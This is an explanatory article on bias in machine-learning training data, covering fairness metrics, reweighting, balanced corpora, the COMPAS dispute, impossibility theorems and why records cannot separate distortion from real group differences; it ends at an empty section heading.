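# The limits of fairness metrics, reweighting and balanced corpora as remedies for human bias in data

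## What bias, fairness metrics, reweighting and balanced corpora are

Machine-learning models find patterns in records of past cases and apply them to new ones. Where people have treated some groups worse than others, or have recorded them less carefully, the records reflect this, and a model trained on them tends to repeat the pattern. Developers have three standard remedies. They can use a fairness metric to measure how differently a model treats groups, reweight the training records so that some count more than others, or train on a balanced corpus, which is a data collection selected, edited or extended so that groups appear equally often or in equal roles.

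"Bias" has several meanings in this field. Here it means a systematic departure from a stated standard, so anyone claiming bias has to state the standard. A hiring model may select men and women at equal rates but make mistakes about women more often. It is then biased if the standard is equal error rates, but not if the standard is equal selection rates. Gender, ethnicity and nationality are examples of group attributes, which are characteristics by which people are compared.

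Lawmakers have begun to require some of this work. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, according to the European Commission's *Article 10*, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed that duty until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. New York City's Local Law 144, which is in force, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool without a bias audit from the past year, as DCWP, the enforcing agency, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. But in December 2025, state auditors found that the agency had no effective enforcement system, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

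### How a model learns from labelled records

A company that wants software to sort job applications might train it on a table with one row for each past applicant. Most columns hold features, such as years of experience, highest degree and postcode. One column holds the label, which is the outcome the model should learn to predict. Here, the label is whether the company hired the person.

The model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Training starts from arbitrary values. The software puts one applicant's features through the formula and gets a prediction, say a 70% chance of "hired". It compares this with the label and computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from what the record shows. Then it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and it repeats this over the whole table many times. Ordinary training looks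 for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of rows, f is the model, xᵢ stands for the features of person i, and yᵢ is that person's label.

Every row counts equally in this average. If 5% of the rows describe members of some group, the model can do badly on that group with little effect on the average. The formula also treats every label as correct. If managers turned down capable women, training pushes the model towards turning down similar women, because that matches the labels.

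Language models learn in much the same way, except that nobody has to fill in a label column. The software hides the next word of a text, the model predicts it, and the word the author wrote serves as the label. Image models often learn from captions and tags that people typed for other purposes.

### How human bias enters the records

Bias can enter before anyone records an outcome, through the choice of who is in the data. A hospital's files leave out people who could not afford to come. Text from the web comes mostly from people who write online, in the languages that dominate there. Representation bias occurs when groups appear in the data in unequal numbers. The standard has to be explicit here too, because equal numbers and numbers in proportion to the population are different targets, and a collection can meet one without meeting the other.

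Records often hold a stand-in for the thing of interest. Arrests stand in for offences, and spending on treatment stands in for illness. If the police patrol one district more heavily than another, its residents are arrested more often for the same conduct. The arrest data may then be misleading as a record of crime, even if every entry is accurate. Under the legal text that the European Commission publishes, developers must attend to the assumptions they make about what their data are supposed to measure and represent.

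Human judgement enters data most directly through the labels. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes an employment bureau that has kept data on job candidates for years. The bureau counts a match as successful if the company hired the applicant, but companies have systematically favoured white men for board-level posts. A model trained on these labels learns that preference along with anything the labels indicate about ability. This is an example of label bias, in which recorded outcomes are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another.

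Label bias can arise without prejudice. In another of Kamiran and Calders's scenarios, several researchers each survey hospital patients in a different region, using vague questions such as whether the patient is anxious. The researcher covering the area around Eindhoven is quicker than the others to answer yes, so patients there appear unusually anxious in the combined data. Treating this as a labelling problem means assuming, as Kamiran and Calders openly do, that the regions differ more in their interviewers than in their patients.

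Text and pictures can also contain association bias, which means that the data or the model links one group to a trait or role more strongly than it links other groups. If "nurse" appears near "she" far more often than near "he", or if photographs of kitchens mostly show women, a model learns the connection. This can happen even if every sentence and photograph is accurate, because the pattern exists only in the totals.

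### Embeddings and proxies

Models calculate with numbers, so they first turn each word, sentence or image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Training adjusts these lists so that similar items end up close together. Words count as similar, roughly, when they appear among the same other words, so "nurse" ends up near "doctor" and "hospital".

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose, using invented figures, that the similarity of "nurse" is 0.62 to "she" and 0.48 to "he". The difference, 0.14, measures one instance of association bias, using the standard that an occupation's name should be equally close to both pronouns.

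A proxy is a feature that carries information about a group attribute without naming it. Postcodes are the usual example, because people of different ethnic backgrounds often live in different districts. A first name, a career gap, membership of a sports club or the embedding of a whole CV can also be a proxy. A model can therefore still use information about gender after the gender column is deleted. Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, after the old practice among American lenders of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Developers can also delete the features most closely correlated with the group attribute, but this may remove information that the prediction needs. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, Illinois has barred employers who use AI from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups since January 2026.

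Researchers can measure how much proxy information a table contains. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) assembles 44 datasets for fairness research and records how well the other features in each one predict the group attribute. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a model, given one random member of a group and one random non-member, gives the member the higher score. It is 0.5 when the other features predict the attribute no better than chance and 1 when they predict it perfectly.

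The group attribute can also itself be a proxy for something missing from the data. A bank would like to know whether a borrower's family could help with the mortgage after a job loss, but it can hardly observe this. If family support correlates with ethnicity, using ethnicity makes the bank's predictions more accurate. Kamiran and Calders use this case to show that a practice can make economic sense and still be illegal discrimination.

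### The main fairness metrics

Suppose a city trains a model to flag welfare applications for investigation, as Amsterdam did, and later learns which applications contained a serious error. The invented figures below cover 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error, flagged (true positives) | 15 | 30 |
| Error, not flagged (false negatives) | 5 | 10 |
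| No error, flagged (false positives) | 10 | 20 |
| No error, not flagged (true negatives) | 70 | 40 |

The four counts in a column form that group's confusion matrix. They also give the group's base rate, which is the share of the group that has the outcome being predicted. The base rate is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. All the usual group metrics compare fractions calculated from these counts.

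**Statistical parity** holds when every group is flagged or selected at the same rate. The model flags 25 of 100 people in group A and 50 of 100 in group B, so it fails. Some authors call this condition "demographic parity". The gap can be expressed as a difference of 25 percentage points or as a ratio, with group A's rate half of group B's. Kamiran and Calders use the difference but say a ratio is equally defensible. New York's audits use measures of this kind. The law's term is "bias audit", but *Null Compliance* (2024) uses "disparate impact audit" instead, because the audits measure only that one kind of bias, and only by race and gender.

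The **false positive rate** is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. In group A, 80 people made no error and the model flagged 10 of them, or 12.5%. In group B, 60 people made no error and it flagged 20, or 33%. The **false negative rate** is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses. It is 25% in both groups (5 of 20 in A and 10 of 40 in B).

**Equalized odds** requires the false negative rate and the false positive rate to each be the same in every group. The model in the table meets this requirement for false negatives but not for false positives, so it does not satisfy equalized odds.

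The **false discovery rate** is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. It is 10 of 25 in group A and 20 of 50 in group B, so 40% in both. It is easily confused with the false positive rate because both have the same numerator, which is ten people in group A, and differ only in the denominator. An honest applicant who wants to know how likely the model is to flag her needs the false positive rate, while an investigator who wants to know what share of the flagged files are clean needs the false discovery rate.

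**Calibration** applies to models that give a score instead of a yes or no. A score is calibrated if, among people who receive a score of 0.6, about 60% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Fairness researchers ask for this within each group. If the welfare model gave only two scores, 0.6 to everyone it flags and 0.12 to everyone else, the score of 0.6 would be right for both groups, because 15 of 25 flagged applications in one group and 30 of 50 in the other contain an error. The score of 0.12 would be right on average, because 15 of the 125 unflagged applications contain an error, but wrong for each group, where the true shares are about 7% and 20%.

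Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, state such conditions in terms of probability. Here f(X) is the model's output, Y is the outcome and Z is the group. Statistical parity means that f(X) is independent of Z, so knowing someone's group does not help predict the model's output. Equalized odds means that f(X) is independent of Z among people with the same Y. Predictive parity, a condition close to calibration, means that Y is independent of Z among people with the same f(X).

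The example model treats the groups alike by one metric and very differently by another, and there are proofs about when such conflicts are unavoidable. Statistical parity requires only the model's outputs and people's groups. The other metrics also require outcomes, which come from the same kind of record that may contain label bias. All of them require knowing each person's group, which is often sensitive information. The European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act exceptionally allow developers to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, provided that other data would not do, nobody else gets access, and they delete the data afterwards.

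### Reweighting

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts and leaves its contents alone. The classic version comes from Kamiran and Calders, who spell it "reweighing". They start from what the table would look like if group and label were statistically independent, that is, if knowing a person's group revealed nothing about the label. The expected share of each combination would then be the share of the group times the share of the label. Dividing this by the share that the data really show gives the weight:

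weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

Suppose a company had 100 past applicants, 60 men and 40 women, and hired 36 of the men (60%) and 12 of the women (30%). Men were 60% of applicants, and 48% of all applicants were hired. If hiring were independent of sex, hired men would make up 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288 of all applicants. They actually make up 0.36, so reweighting gives each hired man a weight of 0.288 / 0.36 = 0.8. The same calculation gives the weights for hired women, rejected men and rejected women.

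| | People in the data | Expected under independence | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hired men | 36 | 28.8 | 0.8 |
| Rejected men | 24 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| Hired women | 12 | 19.2 | 1.6 |
| Rejected women | 28 | 20.8 | about 0.74 |

With these weights, hired men count as 28.8 out of 60 and hired women as 19.2 out of 40. Both are 48%, the company's overall hiring rate. The weights still add up to 60 for men and 40 for women, so neither group's total influence changes.

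In training, the software multiplies each person's loss by that person's weight, then averages the results. A mistake about a hired woman counts twice as much in the average as the same mistake about a hired man. The software needs the group attribute to set the weights but not to score new applicants. The procedure is simple, and AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, includes it as a ready-made step.

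For learning methods that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders propose resampling, which copies some records at random and drops others until each of the four combinations reaches its expected size, here roughly 29, 31, 19 and 21. A variant copies and drops the borderline cases first, on the theory that discrimination most often changes the decision for people near the cut-off. A more intrusive method, which they call massaging, rewrites labels. It relabels the most promising rejected women as "hired" and the same number of the least promising hired men as "rejected". Their formula for the number of pairs is the gap in hiring rates times the sizes of the two groups, divided by the total. Here that is 0.3 × 40 × 60 / 100 = 7.2, which they would round up to 8. The hiring rate would then be 50% for women and about 47% for men, a slight overshoot.

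The four weights depend only on group and label, so every hired woman gets a weight of 1.6 whatever her qualifications. In *A refined reweighing technique for nondiscriminatory classification*, Liang, Hsieh and Lee (2024) see this as a weakness because other features may be proxies for the group, so their version lets the weights vary with those features too. A tuning parameter controls how far the new weights may differ from Kamiran and Calders's original ones, and at a high enough setting the two sets are identical.

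### Balanced corpora

The simplest way to balance a collection is to make the counts equal. A developer could drop 20 of the 60 men at random, leaving 40 men and 40 women. This corrects a shortage of women, but the hiring rates would still be about 60% for men and 30% for women, because about 24 of the remaining men and 12 of the women would be hires.

Removing that link requires balancing group and label together, which Schrouff and colleagues call joint balancing. Reweighting is one way to do it. Another is to make all four combinations of group and label the same size. Cutting each to 12, the number of hired women, would leave 48 of the 100 records. Copying records until each combination has 36 would keep every record, but each hired woman would appear three times. Either way, the overall hiring rate becomes 50%, whereas the weights above keep it at 48%.

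Free text has no gender column and no fixed set of combinations to count, so editors balance it by changing the sentences. In counterfactual augmentation, they add copies of sentences with the group words swapped, such as "She is a surgeon" for "He is a surgeon". If the swapping is complete, each occupation appears equally often with "he" and "she". The editors need a list of word pairs, but some words have more than one counterpart. English "her", for example, corresponds sometimes to "him" and sometimes to "his". First names also have to be paired, and in Spanish or German, articles and adjectives may have to change along with the noun. Some swaps produce false sentences, such as one about a female pope in 1978, and the editors have to decide whether to keep them.

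Filtering removes unwanted text from a corpus. The crudest filters discard any page that contains a word from a list of slurs and sexual terms. More flexible filters use a classifier, a second model trained on examples that people have rated as acceptable or offensive. The classifier scores each page, and developers discard those above a threshold they choose. Both kinds of filter depend on someone's decision about which text is unwanted, and that decision can favour some groups over others. Both also examine one page at a time, so they can detect an insult but not the tendency of "nurse" to occur with "she", which is spread over millions of pages that contain nothing a filter is designed to remove.

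## Proofs about which fairness metrics can hold together

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of people assessed before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked criminal records to see who had been arrested again within two years. The reporters treated anyone who scored above 4 on the 10-point scale as flagged.

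| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica compared the false positive rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high score, and the reporters concluded that COMPAS was biased against them. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, compared the figures in the last row. A flagged defendant was about equally likely to reoffend whether Black or white, so the company considered the score fair. ProPublica also put this figure at about 60% for both races. Both calculations were right, but they divide the same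 counts by different totals.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error in ProPublica's data had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the last row of the table but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that COMPAS could not have passed both tests. Her argument rests on an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

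FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, and FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly. It equals one minus the false discovery rate.

The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the model flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them, who are the true positives. Of all the people flagged, a fraction PPV are true positives and 1 − PPV are false positives, so the number of false positives is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate, and N cancels.

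Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and a model has a PPV of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the model flags 350 of them. A PPV of 0.7 means it flags 500 people in all, so there are 150 false positives among the 500 who did not reoffend, a rate of 0.30. In the second group, it flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 300 people in all, so there are 90 false positives among the 700 who did not reoffend, a rate of about 0.13. The false positive rates must differ because the base rate, PPV and false negative rate together determine the false positive rate in each group.

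A developer could insist on equal false positive rates and let the false negative rates differ. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.13 with the same PPV, the model would have to miss 70% of that group's reoffenders, while still missing only 30% in the second group.

In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the PPVs and false negative rates had been equal, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. It was 1.9 times as high, so the difference in base rates explains only part of the gap. At this cut-off COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones, which widened the gap, while the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrowed it a little. Chouldechova found substantial imbalance at a cut-off of 7 as well as at 4, which some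 critics thought too low.

She also worked out what the imbalance would mean if flagged defendants got the maximum penalty and everyone else got the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalties for the two groups would differ by the difference in false positive rates times the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. If that gap were a year, Black defendants who would not reoffend would get about two and a half extra months on average, based on ProPublica's figures.

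### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any cut-off. They asked for three things:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

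The last two conditions apply the idea of equal false negative and false positive rates to scores. According to the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof of this kind. Let a be the average score of people with the outcome and b the average score of people without it. Under the last two conditions, a and b are the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so:

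p₁ = p₁a + (1 − p₁)b

p₂ = p₂a + (1 − p₂)b

Subtracting the second line from the first gives p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(a − b). If the base rates differ, dividing both sides by p₁ − p₂ leaves a − b = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a must be 1 and b must be 0. Everyone with the outcome therefore has a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

If the base rates are equal, the subtraction gives 0 = 0, which places no constraint on the scores. Giving everyone the shared base rate as a score then meets all three conditions, although such a score cannot distinguish between people. Equal base rates make joint equality possible but do not guarantee it. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to software.

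The theorem rules out exact equality on all three conditions at once. A second theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues covers near-equality. As the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the data must approach one of the two exceptions. Neither theorem implies that reducing one gap always widens another. In the example above, suppose better data raised the PPV to 0.9 and cut the false negative rate to 0.1 in both groups. The false positive rates would fall to 0.10 and about 0.04, narrowing the gap between them from 17 percentage points to 6, with the other two metrics still equal.

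Other pairs of metrics conflict too. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ between groups, a score that satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds carries no information about the outcome, and no score can satisfy both statistical parity and calibration.

The paper's main theorem is that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify fairness, even if base rates are equal. A criterion here is a comparison of averages between two groups, such as the average number of people selected. Any finite list of these averages can match while the groups still differ in some other respect, which a further criterion would detect. This standard is very demanding, since any difference in the distribution of people's features counts as potential unfairness, and many such differences may not matter to anyone. On COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure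 after only two criteria, though these were computed to be the most informative and were not the ones auditors normally use.

### Error rates and the spread of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to comparing error rates at all, because error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on how the decision-maker treats that group. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 30%. In the first, every person has a 30% risk. In the second, half have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk. A judge who knows these risks exactly detains everyone above 40%. The judge detains nobody in the first group, so its false positive rate is zero. In the second, the judge detains 50 of every 100 people. Of the 70 who would not have reoffended, 25 are detained, so the false positive rate is 36%. The rates differ only because risk is spread differently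 in the two groups, since the judge assessed everyone's risk correctly and applied the same rule to both.

Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of arrest for a violent offence in the Broward County data, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested for one. They assumed that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies detaining anyone with a risk above 25%. The best way to equalise false positive rates is then to use a threshold of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants, whose false positive rate is higher under a common threshold. (One sentence in the paper assigns the thresholds the other way round, but the discussion that follows it only makes sense this way.) White defendants with a risk of 20% would be detained, while Black defendants with a risk of 30% would be released. If most victims live in the same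 community as the offender, the more lenient threshold would also harm Black residents.

A high false positive rate for a group doesn't always mean that the model has poor information about that group. In this case, the area under the ROC curve was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. A developer could also equalize false positive rates without helping anyone, by deliberately making predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel did this to the predictions for Black defendants by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them their average score. The false positive rates became equal when the area had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

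Calibration does not rule out discrimination. A bank that wants to avoid Black customers could score applicants only by zip code and ignore their incomes and credit histories. If Black and white residents of the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race, yet the bank turns away creditworthy people who live in poorer areas. Scores calibrated for one attribute may also not be calibrated for another. For example, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5.

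Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. This is persuasive if the recorded outcome is the one that matters and errors in recording it do not favour any group. They call such biased errors perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field.

### Combinations of attributes

A model can satisfy a fairness metric for each attribute separately and still fail it badly for subgroups defined by two attributes together. The invented figures below show how many people a model flags in each of four subgroups of 100.

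| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 40 | 10 |
| Women | 10 | 40 |

The model flags 25% of men and 25% of women, and 25% of younger and 25% of older people, so separate audits by sex and age would both find statistical parity. But younger men are four times as likely to be flagged as younger women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit a party.

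Checking every subgroup is difficult because ten yes-or-no attributes already produce 1,024 full combinations, most of which will contain few people. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts that Kearns and colleagues showed that finding the worst-treated subgroup is as hard as a known learning problem. That problem has no efficient general solution, but ordinary machine-learning methods often handle it well in practice. They therefore set up a game in which one program, the auditor, searches for the subgroup with the largest violation, and another, the learner, adjusts the model to reduce it. The auditor then searches again. The review also reports that a 2019 follow-up study found frequent subgroup violations after standard corrections, including reweighting, had achieved parity on single attributes.

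### Effects after the decision

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied how decision rules that satisfy a fairness metric later affect the groups they are applied to. They modelled a bank whose customers gain 75 points on their credit score if they repay a loan and lose 150 if they default. A loan therefore raises a person's expected score only if their chance of repayment is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank can expect to profit only from people whose chance of repayment is above 80%, so a profit-maximizing bank lends to people who can expect to benefit.

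Under statistical parity, however, the bank must lend to both groups at the same rate, so it has to lower its cut-off for the group with lower scores, and the new cut-off may be below two thirds. Liu and colleagues simulated this with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With the four-to-one ratio, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. With a ratio of ten to one, the bank was so cautious that equal lending rates did not lower the average. Requiring equal lending rates only among people who would repay did not lower it at either ratio.

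The simulation uses real score distributions, but it assumes the sizes of the gains and losses, follows people for only one round, and assumes that a refusal does the applicant no harm. Liu and colleagues also prove that fairness constraints help under a wider range of conditions if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group can repay. The simulation therefore shows that statistical parity can backfire in lending, but not how often it does.

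### Approximate fairness on several metrics

Few practitioners need gaps of exactly zero, so Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, examined what becomes possible if PPVs, false positive rates and false negative rates may differ slightly between groups. They used a solver to count the workable combinations of these rates, in steps of one percentage point, across a wide range of base rates. The solver found 3,640 combinations with no difference allowed and 199,314 with differences of up to ten points allowed. With a five-point tolerance, there were many combinations as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than about 20 points.

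They also tested 16 prediction tasks from five datasets. For each task, an optimisation program searched for a selection of people that was 70% correct and kept all three gaps small. The table gives some of the results.

| Task and groups | Base rates | List sizes that worked, as a share of all people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment, women and men | 44% and 49% | All |
| Travel time to work, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
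| Diabetes risk, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian-language exam, women and men | 4% and 11% | None |
| German exam, rural and urban pupils | 27% and 9% | None |

Conflicts between metrics are often milder than one might expect from the theorems, especially when base rates are close together and near 50%. Bell and colleagues showed that fair selections exist, but their program had everyone's actual outcome when it drew up the lists. A model that has to predict outcomes from incomplete features may not find such selections.

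Whether the gap between groups is measured as a difference or a ratio also matters. If a model with a PPV of 0.7 misses 90% of reoffenders in both of the earlier groups, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the false positive rates are about 4% and 2%. The difference is within a five-point tolerance, mainly because the model flags hardly anyone. But the first rate is still 2.3 times the second, exactly as it was when the model caught 70% of reoffenders.

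Matsui Smola and Smola derive a minimum for the unfairness of a useful model. For a yes-or-no decision, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by how informative the model is, measured as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. If base rates differ by 20 percentage points and this measure is 0.5, the gaps must add up to at least 10 points. This minimum is small when base rates are similar.

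In tests on income and COMPAS data, most methods for learning fair features fell well short of the best trade-off mathematically possible. Requiring exact equalized odds worsened predictions only for the group that was easier to predict. Whether that loss counts as small depends on what the predictions are for.

Bell and colleagues also cite some evidence from public policy. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised false negative rates in four policy problems with almost no loss of PPV. Their target was much easier than the one in the theorems because they did not try to equalise every metric.

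### Choosing a metric as a value judgement

If metrics still conflict, someone has to decide which matters most, and several of these researchers consider that legitimate. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Bell and colleagues say the choice depends on value judgements and requires discussion with the people affected. When a school uses a model to choose pupils for tutoring, for example, the main harm is to those who need help and do not get it, which is a reason to compare false negative rates. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that courts may have most reason to care about equal error rates, and employers about selecting from each group at the same rate. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) also argues that inconsistency between metrics need not prevent responsible AI.

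On this view, the theorems don't justify abandoning fairness metrics, but they do mean that a vendor cannot settle a dispute by passing one test, since people disagree partly about which test to use. Corbett-Davies and Goel would go further and drop equal error rates as a goal, instead explicitly estimating how much harm each kind of decision does and whom it benefits. That also requires value judgements, such as how many people it is acceptable to detain to prevent one crime.

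People can more easily challenge a choice of fairness metric if the results for other metrics are public. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies reporting a single metric can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see. It reports gaps in both selection rates and error rates for each of its eight domains.

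## Why records alone cannot separate distortion from social structure

Two groups may have different recorded rates because they actually differ, often for social reasons, or because officials treat and record them differently. Either cause can produce the same data.

### Identical records from different worlds

Suppose police records cover two groups of 1,000 people each and list 300 offenders in group A and 200 in group B. The records may be accurate. Or perhaps 200 people offended in each group, and the police also recorded 100 innocent people in group A as offenders. Or perhaps 300 people offended in each group, and the police missed 100 of those in group B.

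| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded offenders in every case | 300 | 200 |
| Actual offenders if the records are accurate | 300 | 200 |
| Actual offenders if 100 records in group A are false | 200 | 200 |
| Actual offenders if the police missed 100 people in group B | 300 | 300 |

All three cases could produce identical data, row for row. An analyst who collected a million more records of the same kind would learn the recorded rates of 30% and 20% more precisely, but would still not know which case is real. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several states of the world would produce the same data.

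Fairness metrics do not help separate distortion from social structure when they are computed from the same records. A model that flags exactly the 500 recorded offenders makes no errors when an auditor compares it with the records, so it satisfies equalized odds. If 100 of the records are false, all in group A, the model's actual false positive rate is 12.5% in group A (100 of 800 innocent people) and zero in group B. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) warns that audits based on biased data can mislead.

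Joint balancing does not solve the problem either. Kamiran and Calders's formula gives recorded offenders a weight of 0.83 in group A and 1.25 in group B, and gives everyone else 1.07 in group A and 0.94 in group B. Each group then has a weighted total of 250 offenders, or 25%. That rate is wrong in all three cases, since the true rates are 30% in A and 20% in B, 20% in both, or 30% in both. Balancing does remove the gap between the groups, which is correct if they offend equally often. But it gives false and true records of offending in the same group the same weight, so if 100 of group A's records are false, they still make up a third of its recorded offenders and keep the label "offender".

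### True qualities and observed records

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) generalise the problem by distinguishing the "construct space", which contains the qualities a decision-maker would like to use, from the "observed space", which contains what anyone can measure. A university may want applicants with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but it can only observe something like a score on a grit questionnaire. An employer wants people who know the job but observes their years of experience.

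Each space has a measure of distance, so we can ask whether two applicants who are truly alike also look alike on paper. The distortion of the records is the largest difference, over all pairs of people, between their true distance and their recorded distance. Friedler and colleagues call it structural bias when the records distort the distances between groups much more than the distances within them.

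Nobody can observe the construct space, so anyone who wants to guarantee a fair decision has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues find two assumptions in the literature, usually unstated:

- **"What you see is what you get"**: the distortion is small, so the records can stand in for the true qualities.
- **"We're all equal"**: the true qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so large recorded differences are errors.

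The second assumption can be a policy as well as a belief. An admissions officer may think that applicants from poor districts are less well prepared at 18 and still think the university should not hold their schools against them. Friedler and colleagues cite John Roemer's view that much depends on up to what age society should equalize opportunity. Both assumptions may also be false. In the police example, the true rates could be 27% and 20%, with 30 false records in group A.

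Each assumption justifies a different remedy. If the records are accurate, a rule that treats people with similar records similarly is fair to individuals. If the groups are alike, a rule that gives them similar outcomes, such as statistical parity, does not discriminate between them. Friedler and colleagues prove both results and show that each remedy does harm under the wrong assumption. If the groups truly differ, equal outcomes give members of the better-qualified group worse decisions than their abilities justify. If the records are structurally biased, treating people with similar records similarly carries the bias into the decisions.

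The guarantee for equal outcomes covers groups, not individuals. If 100 of group A's records are false and the police pick 250 of its 300 recorded offenders at random, about 83 of those 250 will be innocent, even if the police also pick 250 people from group B. The guarantee for individuals is limited too, because a yes-or-no decision needs a cut-off, and two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of it.

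### Checking a measurement against outside evidence

Social scientists have methods for testing whether a record measures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, recommend these methods to computer scientists, who often treat a measurement as the same as the thing it measures. COMPAS, for example, used new arrests as its measure of reoffending, a measure that includes false arrests and misses crimes that led to no arrest.

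The tests assess reliability and validity. A reliable measurement gives the same result when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years of experience whose effectiveness score, calculated from his pupils' test results, went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. A valid measurement gives the right result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random errors are a problem of reliability and systematic errors are a problem of validity. Averaging over many records reduces random errors but not systematic ones. For instance, men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more, so a larger sample would not correct a comparison of their heights.

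Jacobs and Wallach describe several kinds of validity, and some of them could help to tell the three police cases apart:

- **Content validity**: the measurement covers everything relevant and nothing else. Arrests fail as a measure of crime.
- **Convergent validity**: it agrees with other measurements of the same thing. The comparison is only useful if the other measurement does not share the fault. COMPAS scores would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, which would prove little.
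- **Discriminant validity**: it does not track something else, such as race, more closely than the thing itself does.
- **Predictive validity**: it predicts related facts that were not used to construct it. Researchers found a biased health-cost algorithm partly by comparing its scores with patients' actual illnesses.

All but the first of these checks need information from outside the records, such as a survey of victims or a fresh investigation of a random sample of cases. Such information exists for some crimes. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, cite evidence that groups commit certain offences at similar rates but are arrested at very different rates. This evidence supports the assumption that the groups are alike for these offences, which arrest data could not have done. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, so this kind of evidence usually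 makes one explanation more likely without ruling out the others.

### When a fairness constraint can correct biased records

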